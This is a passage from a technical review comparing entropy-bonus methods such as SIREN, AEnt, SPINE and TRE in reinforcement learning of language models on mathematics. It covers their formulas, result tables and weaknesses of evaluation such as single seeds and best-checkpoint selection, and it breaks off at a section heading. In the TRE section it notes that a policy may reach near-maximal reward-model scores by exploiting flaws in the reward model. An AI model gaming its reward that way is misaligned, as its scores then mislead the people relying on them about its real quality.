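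With these settings, the coefficient responds much faster when entropy explodes than when it collapses. Entropy cannot fall more than 0.15 below the band, so each update can raise the coefficient by at most 0.0003, and climbing from 0.002 to the ceiling takes at least 24 updates. But an entropy of 0.94 lowers the coefficient to its floor in one update.

AEnt's coefficient never falls below 0.0006, so the bonus never becomes a penalty, however high entropy climbs. When entropy is too high, the rule only weakens the bonus and relies on the reward to bring entropy down, which fits Shen's description of reward maximisation as consuming entropy. But when all responses to a question receive the same reward, the reward doesn't lower entropy.

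The reward-driven update sometimes raises entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, GRPO with clip-higher increased entropy during training, and did so faster with more updates per batch. AEnt could not reverse such a rise, whereas SIREN would counteract it once entropy exceeded the anchor.

AEnt has a different advantage because its coefficient accumulates over repeated updates. If holding entropy at 0.15 takes a coefficient of 0.004, the updates will eventually reach that value and stay there, without the gap that SIREN leaves. However, AEnt can overshoot, because after a long collapse the coefficient stays high until entropy has risen past the top of the band. Shen's limits on the coefficient contain this overshoot. Ant Group's code also has an optional term, off by default, that pulls the coefficient back towards its starting value.

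### Adaptive against constant coefficients

Shen compared AEnt with a version that kept the clamped entropy but held the coefficient constant. Test scores were similar, but with the constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply midway through training and responses grew much longer, repeating reasoning patterns that did not raise the score. The adaptive coefficient kept entropy and response length under control.

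The benefit in this comparison was therefore shorter answers at the same accuracy. Shorter answers help in practice because generating long responses takes up much of the compute used in training, but this result is not evidence that holding entropy in a band makes the policy better at mathematics. Shen reports the result as specific to this experiment and observes only a correlation between entropy and length. He suggests elsewhere that a less certain model tends to continue writing. Length could also affect entropy, if long, wandering responses contain more positions where the policy is unsure.

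Both versions used the clamp, but entropy still exploded in one of them, so it was the adjustable coefficient that contained entropy in the other.

### SPINE's moving band

Wu and colleagues compared SPINE with ordinary test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which updates every token. Both use the majority answer among eight samples as a pseudo-label. During a TTRL run on AMC problems, mean token entropy rose, spiked and then collapsed. Agreement among the samples kept increasing while responses became shorter and accuracy eventually fell. SPINE's band is meant to prevent both the spike and the collapse.

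For each response, SPINE takes the entropies $H_t$ at the selected forking tokens and computes their median $\mu$ and a measure of spread $s$:

$$s = 1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_t\,|H_t - \mu|, \qquad H_{\text{low}} = \max(0,\ \mu - s), \qquad H_{\text{high}} = \mu.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes $s$ equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve, and a floor of one millionth keeps $s$ above zero. The training loss then includes, averaged over tokens and only at the forking tokens,

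$$\beta_\ell\,\max(0,\ H_{\text{low}} - H_t) + \beta_u\,\max(0,\ H_t - H_{\text{high}}).$$

In the ten-token example, SPINE selects "Suppose" (1.28 nats), "Then" (0.90) and "even" (0.67). The median is 0.90 and the spread is 0.33, so the band runs from about 0.56 to 0.90. Only "Suppose" is outside the band, so the penalty lowers its entropy.

That outcome is typical because the formula sets the upper limit at the median, which always leaves close to half of the selected tokens above the band. If the entropies followed a bell curve, the penalty would push 50% of them down and only 16% up. Wu and colleagues chose this asymmetry because extra randomness amplifies the errors in pseudo-labels. Unless $\beta_\ell$ is much larger than $\beta_u$, SPINE's band penalizes entropy on balance.

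The band also moves, because SPINE recomputes the median from the current policy. If all the forking tokens in a response lose entropy together, the band falls with them and the penalty does not counter the drop. The penalty can raise the entropy of a position whose entropy has fallen well below that of the others in its response, provided the position still counts as a forking token. It cannot hold the whole policy's entropy at a chosen level, which both SIREN and AEnt attempt.

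Wu and colleagues added the parts one at a time to measure how much each contributed. They used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model for MathVision, a set of math problems with diagrams, and Qwen3-1.7B for the other two benchmarks. Scores are the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one response per problem.

| Method | MathVision | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
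| No training | 19.65 | 10.00 | 25.30 | 18.32 |
| TTRL, all tokens | 22.73 | 26.67 | 56.63 | 35.34 |
| TTRL, top 20% by entropy | 25.12 | 26.67 | 59.03 | 36.94 |
| TTRL, SPINE's selection | 25.49 | 30.00 | 60.24 | 38.58 |
| SPINE's selection and band | 27.18 | 36.67 | 62.65 | 42.17 |

The band added 3.6 points on average, slightly more than selecting tokens did. The gain from the band was two problems on AIME and two on AMC, and every run used one fixed seed. Across all its benchmarks, the full method improved on TTRL by an average of 5.5 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 5.2 with Qwen3-1.7B and 2.8 with the vision-language model.

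These gains are consistent across models but carry over poorly to RLVR. A checker's rewards don't become less accurate as samples grow more varied, so RLVR lacks the main reason for pushing entropy down. Wu and colleagues also note that stable entropy doesn't help when the majority answer is consistently wrong.

### How much entropy to aim for

SIREN uses the starting model's entropy as its target for the whole run. Jiang and colleagues argue that this level suits the particular model and dataset and gives exploration a natural starting point. It also means the user doesn't have to choose a number. But a policy that has learned which of two methods works should be more certain which to use than it was at the start, and an anchored policy can lower its entropy there only by becoming less certain elsewhere or by incurring the penalty. Jiang and colleagues mention a gradually changing schedule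 as future work.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, argue for a target below the starting entropy. Cui and colleagues had fitted a curve on which accuracy rises as entropy falls, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues infer from it that the best level should lie between the starting entropy and zero. Their method, AER, sets the target to a fixed fraction of the starting entropy and moves the coefficient up or down by a constant step, never below zero. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it raised average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 46.0% to 55.4%, and pass@32 from 66.0% to 76.0%. AER uses the full-vocabulary bonus, so a controller can make even an unrestricted bonus useful. Cui and colleagues' remedy, which clips tokens with high covariance, came within half a point of AER's accuracy.

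*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also gives direct evidence that a target at the starting level need not prevent learning. It measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to 1,000 training prompts and used it as a threshold. The bonus, again over the full vocabulary, was active only when entropy was below the threshold, and its coefficient grew at every step that entropy stayed below it. Entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of plain GRPO, which had levelled off early. The comparison had no run with a lower target, so it doesn't show that the starting level is the best one.

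A fixed band avoids tying the target to the starting model but requires tuning. Shen used a different band in each of three set-ups.

| Model and training data | Entropy band | Starting coefficient | Coefficient range | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 0.15–0.24 | 0.002 | 0.0006–0.009 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OpenR1-Math | 0.35–0.62 | 0.0003 | 0.00004–0.001 | 0.0001 |
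| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 0–0.30 | 0.002 | 0.0006–0.005 | 0.001 |

The first two bands do not overlap, although the models are the same size. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier controller with a fixed target of 0.2, because starting entropy varies with the base model, the training data and the sampling temperature. Ant Group's documentation lists the entropy limits, the coefficient and the clamping percentage among the settings to which AEnt is most sensitive, so the adaptive rule replaces one hard-to-tune number with several.

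In the third set-up, the lower limit is zero. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the rule could only lower the coefficient from its starting value of 0.002, which Shen also used for the standard bonus. If AEnt did better there because it prevented an early collapse, as Shen suggests, the band did not cause the improvement.

### What a batch average can hide

SIREN and AEnt both base their adjustments on a single number per batch. SIREN pushes entropy the same way at every selected position, whatever that position's own entropy. Suppose that 70% of the selected positions have an entropy of 0.3 and the other 30% have 1.3. The average is 0.6, so with an anchor of 1.0 SIREN raises entropy at all of them, including those already above the anchor. If half the positions were at 0.2 and half at 2.8, the average would be 1.5, and SIREN would lower entropy even at the half that had nearly collapsed.

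Penalising each position's own distance from the anchor would not be a clean fix. Over $n$ selected positions,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (H_t - H_a)^2 = (\bar H - H_a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(H_t),$$

so the position-by-position version adds a penalty on the variance. It would push every decision point towards the same entropy, although a choice between two proof strategies and a choice among five need not be equally open. SPINE's band has some of this effect, since it pulls in the extremes on both sides.

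Ties in SIREN's mask can also change the average when nothing has changed at the real decisions. In the ten-token example, with the original average of 1.09 as the anchor, the average drops to 0.13 if the policy becomes certain of everything except "Suppose", and the controller applies a bonus. If the mask had kept only "Suppose", the average would have been above the anchor and the controller would have applied a small penalty.

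AEnt's average clamped entropy can stay within its target band even when the policy has effectively collapsed. If a policy puts 99% of its probability on one token at every position and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the tokens that the clamp keeps, its clamped entropy is 0.17 nats, inside the band of 0.15 to 0.24. The reward would normally prevent a policy from reaching this state, but the controller would not. Measured over a 0.95 nucleus, the same policy's entropy would be zero because the nucleus would contain only one token. How informative an entropy target is therefore depends on which tokens the entropy is computed over.

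A batch's average entropy can also match the target while the policy explores too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several entropy coefficients on easy problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and on hard ones from AIME and AMC. Larger coefficients improved accuracy on the hard set and reduced it on the easy set, but a coefficient of 0.1 reduced accuracy on both.

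AER therefore scales the bonus for each question by how far the policy's success rate falls below a chosen pivot. With a pivot of 50%, a question that the policy solves in 2 of 16 attempts gets 75% of the full coefficient, one that it solves half the time gets none, and one that it never solves gets all of it. When the policy never solves a question, the reward does nothing to counter a leak of probability to unlikely tokens, so the rule would be safer with a bonus restricted to likely tokens than with the full-vocabulary bonus that AER uses.

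## Measured effects on accuracy and exploration

In mathematical tests of SIREN, AEnt, TRE and PAEC, a restricted bonus raised mean accuracy by less than three percentage points over training without a bonus. Majority-vote accuracy rose by about six points in two of the tests, but much of that gain came from a few AIME problems. It is also unclear how much the restrictions themselves contribute, because removing one of SIREN's two masks lowered majority-vote accuracy more than removing both.

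### SIREN on three models

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems from the OpenR1-Math collection. They compared SIREN with a full-vocabulary entropy bonus at a coefficient of 0.001 and with Dr.GRPO, which has no bonus. The five benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, a set of AMC problems, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Majority votes used 32 samples per problem on the AIME and AMC benchmarks and eight on MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

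They repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B could solve almost none of the problems, so they trained it on an easier set. Each cell in the table gives maj@k, then avg@k, as percentages averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | No bonus | Full-vocabulary bonus | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.9 / 21.3 | 48.7 / 44.2 | 49.2 / 44.5 | 54.6 / 46.1 |
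| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.8 / 19.4 | 42.3 / 36.3 | 42.7 / 35.2 | 45.1 / 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5 / 1.6 | 7.7 / 7.3 | 7.6 / 6.6 | 10.5 / 8.7 |

SIREN has the highest average in every row. On the 7B model, it leads the full-vocabulary bonus by 5.4 points on majority votes and 1.6 points on mean accuracy.

These averages weight every benchmark equally, so one AIME problem moves them by 0.67 points and one MATH500 problem by only 0.04. By majority vote, SIREN solved 13 of 30 problems on AIME 2024 and 8 of 30 on AIME 2025, compared with 10 and 6 for the full-vocabulary bonus. Those five additional problems account for 3.3 points of the 5.4-point difference. SIREN's 6.6-point lead over the best competing method on each AIME exam amounts to two problems. If two equally good methods differ on only two problems, the same method will solve both half the time.

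SIREN's lead is smaller when every problem counts equally. Judging from the percentages, the AMC set has 83 problems and OlympiadBench has 675, which brings the total across all the benchmarks to 1,318. SIREN's majority answer was right on 62.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for no bonus and 59.9% for the full-vocabulary bonus.

The gains on the 1.5B model also come from the smaller benchmarks. Mean accuracy was lower with SIREN than with no bonus on MATH500 (75.7% against 77.3%) and OlympiadBench (36.0% against 37.5%). Llama improved on AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, but its starting accuracy was so low that the gains are weak evidence of how SIREN would affect a capable model.

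### Majority votes and pass@k

Majority voting benefits from some variety in a policy's samples, because mistakes that differ between samples rarely outvote a recurring correct answer. On the 7B model, the gap between maj@k and avg@k was 18.6 points before training. Training shrank it to 4.5 points without a bonus and 4.7 with the full-vocabulary bonus, but only to 8.5 with SIREN. This fits the claim that SIREN preserves exploration, and it explains why SIREN's lead is larger on majority votes than on mean accuracy.

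Jiang and colleagues also measured pass@k, with $k$ up to 256 on the AIME exams, 128 on AMC and OlympiadBench, and 16 on MATH500. SIREN's advantage grew with $k$ on AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, and it had the best pass@256 on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, SIREN had the highest maj@32 and avg@32, but some baselines did slightly better on pass@k. SIREN seems to have produced correct answers more often on that exam without solving more of its problems.

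Lucky guesses matter more at such large values of $k$. A policy that guessed uniformly from 0 to 999 would find the right answer to about 23% of AIME problems within 256 attempts. The effect is smaller in practice because real policies often repeat the same wrong answers, but it still favours policies with more varied answers. The results on MATH500 and OlympiadBench are better evidence of exploration, because these benchmarks have many more problems and their answers are harder to guess.

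Pass@16 on the validation problems declined during training for Dr.GRPO, and for both the full-vocabulary bonus and SIREN with a coefficient of 0.001. It improved for SIREN with a coefficient of 0.005. Whether SIREN helps exploration therefore depends on the coefficient, even with both masks and the anchor in place.

### What SIREN's masks contribute

Jiang and colleagues removed the nucleus, the peak-entropy mask and the anchor in turn on the 7B model. The last column of the table counts all 1,318 problems equally.

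| Nucleus | Peak-entropy mask | Anchor | maj@k | avg@k | Majority answer correct, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 54.6 | 46.1 | 62.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 49.2 | 43.1 | 56.7% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 48.9 | 44.0 | 56.0% |
| No | No | Yes | 52.3 | 43.6 | 64.2% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 44.3 | 30.6 | 57.7% |
| No bonus | – | – | 48.7 | 44.2 | 60.5% |

The policy did worse with both masks but no anchor than with no entropy bonus, even when the bonus coefficient was only 0.0001. On MATH500, its majority answer was right 81.8% of the time but a single answer was right only 59.9% of the time, so entropy had risen enough to make individual answers unreliable. The masks therefore can't replace a rule that limits entropy.

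The anchor works fairly well without the masks. Alone, it raised majority-vote accuracy by 3.6 points over no bonus, compared with 5.9 points for full SIREN. The gap between maj@k and avg@k was 8.7 points, nearly the same as with full SIREN. But mean accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

Adding both masks to the anchor raised majority-vote accuracy by another 2.3 points, but this gain depends on AIME 2024, where full SIREN solved four more problems. The two versions tied on AIME 2025, and the anchor alone did better on MATH500 (87.4% against 85.0%) and OlympiadBench (49.8% against 46.8%). The anchor alone was also more accurate overall when every problem was counted equally.

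Mean accuracy supports the masks more consistently. Full SIREN led on four of the five benchmarks and by 2.5 points on average, but its lead shrinks to about half a point if every problem is weighted equally.

Adding only one mask to the anchor lowered majority-vote accuracy, by 3.1 points for the peak-entropy mask and 3.4 for the nucleus mask. If these effects added up, full SIREN would have scored 45.8 instead of 54.6. Either the masks help only in combination, or the differences between training runs are as large as the effects.

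Without the nucleus, the peak-entropy mask could plausibly do harm. It would rank positions by entropy over the full vocabulary, so it could select positions where probability had spread to unlikely tokens and strengthen the bonus there.

The nucleus could be ineffective without the peak-entropy mask because SIREN then averages over every position, including the many with no entropy. In the ten-token example, if all the entropies fell by half, the push at "Suppose" would be about 13 times weaker than with the mask. Jiang and colleagues kept the coefficient at 0.005 in every anchored run, so removing the mask also weakened the bonus. A run with a very weak bonus would resemble training without one, and the two averages are almost the same.

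This second explanation does not easily fit the anchor-only run, which also averaged over every position but did much better. On OlympiadBench, the anchor alone solved 70 more problems by majority vote than the anchor with the nucleus. Random variation in the sampled answers is very unlikely to produce this gap. Either the nucleus lowered accuracy, which would not follow from the leakage argument, or results vary widely between training runs. Repeating the four anchored versions with several seeds, and tuning the coefficient for each, would help distinguish these possibilities.

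### AEnt's scores and computing cost

In three set-ups, Shen compared AEnt with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus a full-vocabulary entropy bonus. He tested each model on six mathematics benchmarks, with four samples per problem. The accuracies below are averages of his six benchmark scores.

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | Full-vocabulary bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 31.7% | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
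| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OpenR1-Math | 50.3% | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 35.9% | 51.4% | 51.5% | 54.2% |

The full-vocabulary bonus added less than one point to GRPO in each set-up, and AEnt added another 1.6 to 2.7 points. These gains don't depend mainly on AIME, as SIREN's do. The largest was on OlympiadBench in the third set-up, where AEnt scored 49.3%, the full-vocabulary bonus 43.7% and GRPO 41.2%. GRPO was slightly better than AEnt on MATH500 in the first set-up, and the full-vocabulary bonus was slightly better than AEnt on AMC in the third.

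These gains are weak evidence for restricting the support, because the clamp left out only tokens with almost no probability.

AEnt also reached a given score with less computing. The table gives total GPU hours on A100 processors for the first two set-ups.

| Set-up | Method | Hours to GRPO's best score | Hours to the method's own best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 57 | 57 |
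| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Full-vocabulary bonus | 49 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AEnt | 35 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 237 | 237 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Full-vocabulary bonus | 215 | 238 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AEnt | 186 | 275 |

AEnt matched GRPO's best score in 39% less time in the first set-up and 22% less in the second, although each of its updates required 7–9% more compute. It kept improving after GRPO had stopped, so it took longer to reach its own best score. The time savings are uncertain because a fluctuating test score can cross a threshold early by luck.

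These experiments don't measure exploration directly. Shen reports entropy and mean accuracy but not pass@k, so the higher scores could come from more reliable answers to problems the policy could already solve.

### TRE on larger test sets

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO on 7,500 problems per task. They tested on 5,000 problems per task, which makes their scores much less sensitive to a few lucky answers, and reported mean accuracy over eight samples.

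| Model and task | PPO, no bonus | Full-vocabulary bonus | TRE-K | TRE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| 1.5B, Countdown | 64.1% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| 7B, MATH | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 7B, Countdown | 72.4% | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75.3% |

Both variants beat both baselines in all four comparisons. The gains over PPO are about one point on MATH and two to three on Countdown, and they are similar at both model sizes.

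On Countdown with the 1.5B model, accuracy fell when the bonus covered more tokens. TRE-K scored 66.3% with two tokens and 65.0% with ten, while TRE-P scored 67.0% at a threshold of 0.99 and 65.7% at 0.999. This is consistent with the argument that unlikely tokens do harm, but the strength of the bonus also changed, because TRE's scaling factor falls from 17.2 with two tokens to 5.2 with ten. A nucleus can also be too small, since a threshold of 0.9 did worse than 0.99.

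The third task used a learned reward model to score the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses. With the 1.5B model, the average score was 3.24 under PPO, 3.19 with the full-vocabulary bonus and 3.88 with TRE-P. This is TRE's largest gain over PPO relative to the other methods, but it may not reflect better responses. The reward model's scores on its own training data ranged from −3.5 to 4.0, so an average of 3.88 is close to the top. A policy can reach such scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Huang and colleagues leave this possibility outside the scope of their study.

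### PAEC and the choice of positions

The results for PAEC are more favourable to restricting the bonus by position. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the roughly 17,000 problems in DAPO-Math-17K and tested it on three AIME exams, MATH500 and AMC 2023. Their comparison included AER, which applies the bonus to the full vocabulary with an adaptive coefficient.

| Method | Average maj@k | Average avg@k |
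|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 35.5 | 30.3 |
| Full-vocabulary bonus | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| AER | 38.7 | 32.4 |
| PAEC | 41.6 | 32.7 |
| PAEC without position weights | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| PAEC without the penalty for low entropy | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| PAEC, positions scored by normalised entropy only | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| PAEC, threshold at the 0.3 quantile | 36.6 | 30.6 |

PAEC clearly leads on majority-vote accuracy, but its mean accuracy is almost the same as AER's. Three of the five benchmarks are AIME exams, which account for about four points of PAEC's 4.6-point majority-vote lead over the full-vocabulary bonus. On AIME 2024, PAEC's mean accuracy was 13.6%, compared with 16.3% for the full-vocabulary bonus.

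Removing the position weights lowered both averages, which supports giving some positions more of the bonus than others. When the threshold was lowered so that many more positions counted, PAEC performed slightly worse than the full-vocabulary bonus.

The benefit of weighting positions depends entirely on a small part of the position score. When Yang and colleagues scored positions by normalised entropy alone, PAEC did slightly worse than with no position weights. Adding the term for how close the two leading tokens are, with a weight of 0.3, raised majority-vote accuracy by 3.6 points. Raising the weight to 0.7 reduced that gain by 2.3 points. For a nucleus of two tokens, normalised entropy and closeness rise and fall together, so the extra term doesn't change how such positions rank against each other. It can change their rank against positions with larger nuclei, but a gain of 3.6 points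 is surprisingly large, and some of it may be random variation between runs.

The evidence on exploration is mixed. Yang and colleagues report that PAEC had higher pass@k on AIME 2025 and MATH500. During training, its pass@16 on the validation problems was competitive with that of Clip-Cov, which controls entropy without a bonus.

### Alternatives without an entropy bonus

A restricted bonus is worth its extra complexity only if it does better than simpler ways of slowing entropy collapse. The comparisons include five of these, all of which change the reward-driven update. They are the forking-token rule of Wang and colleagues, the entropy-shaped advantage from *Reasoning with Exploration*, and three methods that limit the update for particular tokens:

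- Clip-Cov, by Cui and colleagues, blocks the update for some of the tokens whose probability and advantage have the highest covariance.
- KL-Cov, from the same paper, leaves those tokens in the update but penalises them for moving away from the policy that sampled them.

- CISPO, from the company MiniMax, caps the ratio between new and old token probabilities but lets every token contribute to the gradient.

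KL-Cov was the strongest alternative in most tests. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, it scored 49.5 on maj@k and 44.5 on avg@k, about the same as the full-vocabulary bonus. Clip-Cov scored 48.2 and 43.0, and the entropy-shaped advantage scored 46.4 and 43.5. Neither beat training without entropy control. The next table compares the mean accuracy of the restricted bonus with that of the best alternative in each test.

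| Test | Best method without a bonus | Restricted bonus | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five benchmarks | KL-Cov, 44.5% | SIREN, 46.1% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five benchmarks | CISPO, 32.3% | PAEC, 32.7% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | KL-Cov, 58.2% | TRE-P, 58.3% | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | KL-Cov, 66.5% | TRE-P, 67.0% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | KL-Cov, 73.8% | TRE-P, 74.3% | 0.5 |
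| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | KL-Cov, 73.4% | TRE-P, 75.3% | 1.9 |

The restricted bonus scores higher than the competing methods in every test, but usually by so little that a different random seed could reverse the order. The leads are larger when answers are chosen by majority vote, at 4.8 points for SIREN and 3.8 for PAEC. The researchers who proposed each restricted bonus also ran the competing methods, and they had more reason to tune their own.

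KL-Cov also matches some of SIREN's effect on exploration. Jiang and colleagues found that it preserved entropy and pass@16 well during training, though its penalty required extra computation.

Clipping thresholds are the simplest control, and they differ between the tests. Jiang and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 in all their runs on the Qwen models, so SIREN's gains there are in addition to any from the higher limit. Huang and colleagues left the limit at 0.2, so some of TRE's gain might disappear if PPO used the higher limit.

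Another alternative is to keep the full-vocabulary bonus and control it better. AER came within 0.3 points of PAEC on mean accuracy, and SIREN's anchor did well without either mask. These results, along with the constant-coefficient runs in which entropy exploded, suggest that controlling the amount of entropy matters at least as much as choosing where to add it.

Excluding unlikely tokens from the entropy bonus may also simply avoid the harm that the standard bonus causes. When Hu and colleagues tested this on AIME 2024, the score was just 0.2 points higher than with no bonus.

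### Single runs and selected checkpoints

Language-model training is random, so two runs with the same settings can end with different scores. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Shen mentions repeating a language-model run with another seed, although Shen repeated his synthetic test 20 times. The main results for TRE and PAEC also give one figure per method, with no measure of the spread between runs. Taking more samples per problem measures one trained policy more precisely, but it doesn't show how much another run would differ.

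Selecting checkpoints by test score also biases the results upward. Shen tested each model during training and reports the checkpoint with the highest average test score. Jiang and colleagues tested their models on the full test sets every ten steps and also kept the best. In a run of 714 steps, that means choosing among about 70 checkpoints. If all 70 were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest score would be more than two standard deviations above the true level.

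Jiang and colleagues then drew new samples from the chosen checkpoint, which removes the bias due to lucky samples but not the bias due to choosing a checkpoint that happens to suit those particular problems. Every method's checkpoint was chosen the same way, so much of the remaining bias should cancel in comparisons, but a method whose scores fluctuate more benefits more. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing checkpoints on AIME 2023, which was not among their test benchmarks.

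Reporting the best checkpoint also hides late failures. If entropy explodes halfway through training, the table shows a checkpoint from before the explosion. The reported scores can understate differences in stability between methods.

Test-time sampling also hides leaks. Shen sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens and within a nucleus of 0.95. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. If 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 tail tokens, that temperature reduces their combined share to about 0.0005%. A policy that often wrote stray tokens during training could therefore produce clean text in the test. The scores measure what the policy learned, but they would miss most of the leakage that the restricted bonus is meant to prevent.

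### Larger models and other subjects

The largest model in any of these tests has 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found that updating only high-entropy tokens helped more as models grew, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that better exploration might also matter more at larger scale. The results so far don't clearly show this trend. SIREN's gain over training without an entropy bonus was larger on the 7B Qwen model than on the 1.5B one, but TRE's gains over PPO on MATH were smaller at 7B than at 1.5B.

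Nearly all the tests use mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. The main exception is *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), in which Liu, Hu and colleagues trained models on medicine, physics and code with only 32 examples per subject. They found that entropy collapses more severely when examples are scarce.

Liu and colleagues' method, HEAL, adds 384 commonsense questions to the training data. Instead of using an entropy bonus, it gives an extra reward to a response if its sequence of token entropies is more like those of responses to the commonsense questions than those of other responses in its own subject. They report that HEAL outperformed existing entropy-regularisation methods in this setting. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base.

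| Training | Medicine | Physics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 examples | 49.2% | 42.6% | 47.4% |
| 32 examples and 384 commonsense questions | 49.3% | 44.1% | 49.5% |
| HEAL | 50.8% | 47.0% | 53.4% |
| 1,000 examples | 56.7% | 44.6% | 51.0% |

In physics and code, HEAL did better than training on 1,000 examples, but in medicine it did much worse. Its extra reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. The results show that entropy-based methods can help outside mathematics, but the experiments did not test a bonus restricted to likely tokens or decision points.

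## Whether the text stays coherent and the added entropy is useful

Accuracy scores don't measure whether a policy trained with a restricted bonus still writes readable text, or whether its extra entropy produces different reasoning or only different wording. A policy could write readable text without varying its reasoning, for example if its solutions differ only in their connecting words.

### Indirect evidence of coherence

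Jiang and colleagues measured SIREN's accuracy, pass@k, entropy during training and perplexity (explained below), and printed some sample responses, but they did not score the text's coherence directly, for example with human or model graders. Shen reports accuracy, entropy and response length for AEnt. The nearest thing to a quality score is the learned reward in Huang and colleagues' third task, but it is not an independent check because training maximised that same reward.

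Accuracy sets a rough lower limit on readability, because a policy rarely reaches the right answer through gibberish. SIREN's mean accuracy on MATH500 was 81.9%, so about four-fifths of its responses there must have been coherent enough to reach a correct answer. On AIME 2025 it was only 17.9%. The incorrect responses may have contained sensible mistakes or broken down into nonsense, and accuracy does not distinguish the two. Reading a random sample of them would be a quick way to find out.

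This limit also applies only to test conditions. The higher temperature in training could have let through many more stray tokens.

Entropy curves can rule out a complete explosion, like the one Jiang and colleagues saw with a full-vocabulary bonus, but they don't reliably show small leaks of probability into the tail. In the three-token example, a 0.1% leak adds only 0.02 nats of entropy, too little to distinguish from the ordinary fluctuations of a training run, but it would put at least one tail token in most 1,000-token responses.

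Text can also become incoherent by repeating itself, even without any strange tokens. Shen saw repeated reasoning patterns when entropy exploded under a constant coefficient. Cao, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *TreeAdv*, found a similar failure in three runs of plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B. Late in training, what they call the average wait count, apparently the number of times a response contains the word "wait", rose above 100 in all three runs while the reward fell. They interpret this as a sign of very long, repetitive or meaningless reasoning. Because these runs had no entropy bonus, repetition in a run with a bonus can't be attributed to the bonus without comparing it to the repetition in a run without one.

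### Why perplexity rises with junk as well as diversity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a response $o$ and the starting model $\pi_0$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(o) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \ln \pi_0(o_t)\right).$$

Jiang and colleagues used the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B to compute the perplexity of responses from their test runs. SIREN's responses had higher perplexity than those of Dr.GRPO and the full-vocabulary bonus. The researchers take this as evidence that SIREN preserves diversity, because earlier work had found that reinforcement learning lowers perplexity as the policy settles on a narrow set of responses.

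The inference has a gap. At one position, the expected surprise of a token that the policy $\pi$ samples is

$$-\sum_a \pi_a \ln \pi_{0,a} = H(\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Perplexity rises with the policy's own entropy and with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. A policy that always wrote the same unusual solution would have zero entropy and no diversity, but its perplexity could be high.

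Junk tokens raise perplexity especially strongly because the logarithm of a tiny probability is large in magnitude. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens with an average surprise of 0.3 nats, which gives a perplexity of 1.35. Replacing ten of them with tokens to which the starting model gives a probability of one in ten million raises the perplexity to 1.58. To raise it as much with sensible tokens, the policy would have to choose a token with a probability of 0.05 instead of one with 0.6 at about 64 positions.

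A response stuck in a loop can have low perplexity, because once a sentence has appeared several times, a language model usually gives the next copy a high probability.

Stray tokens are an unlikely explanation for SIREN's result, because the test temperature removed most tail tokens and the policy was more accurate than the baselines. Greater variety and a larger move away from the starting model are both plausible. Estimating the policy's own entropy on the same responses and subtracting it could separate the two. Plotting the surprise of individual tokens would also help, since stray tokens appear as a few extreme values and unusual but sensible choices as many moderate ones.

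### A correct answer after a failed check

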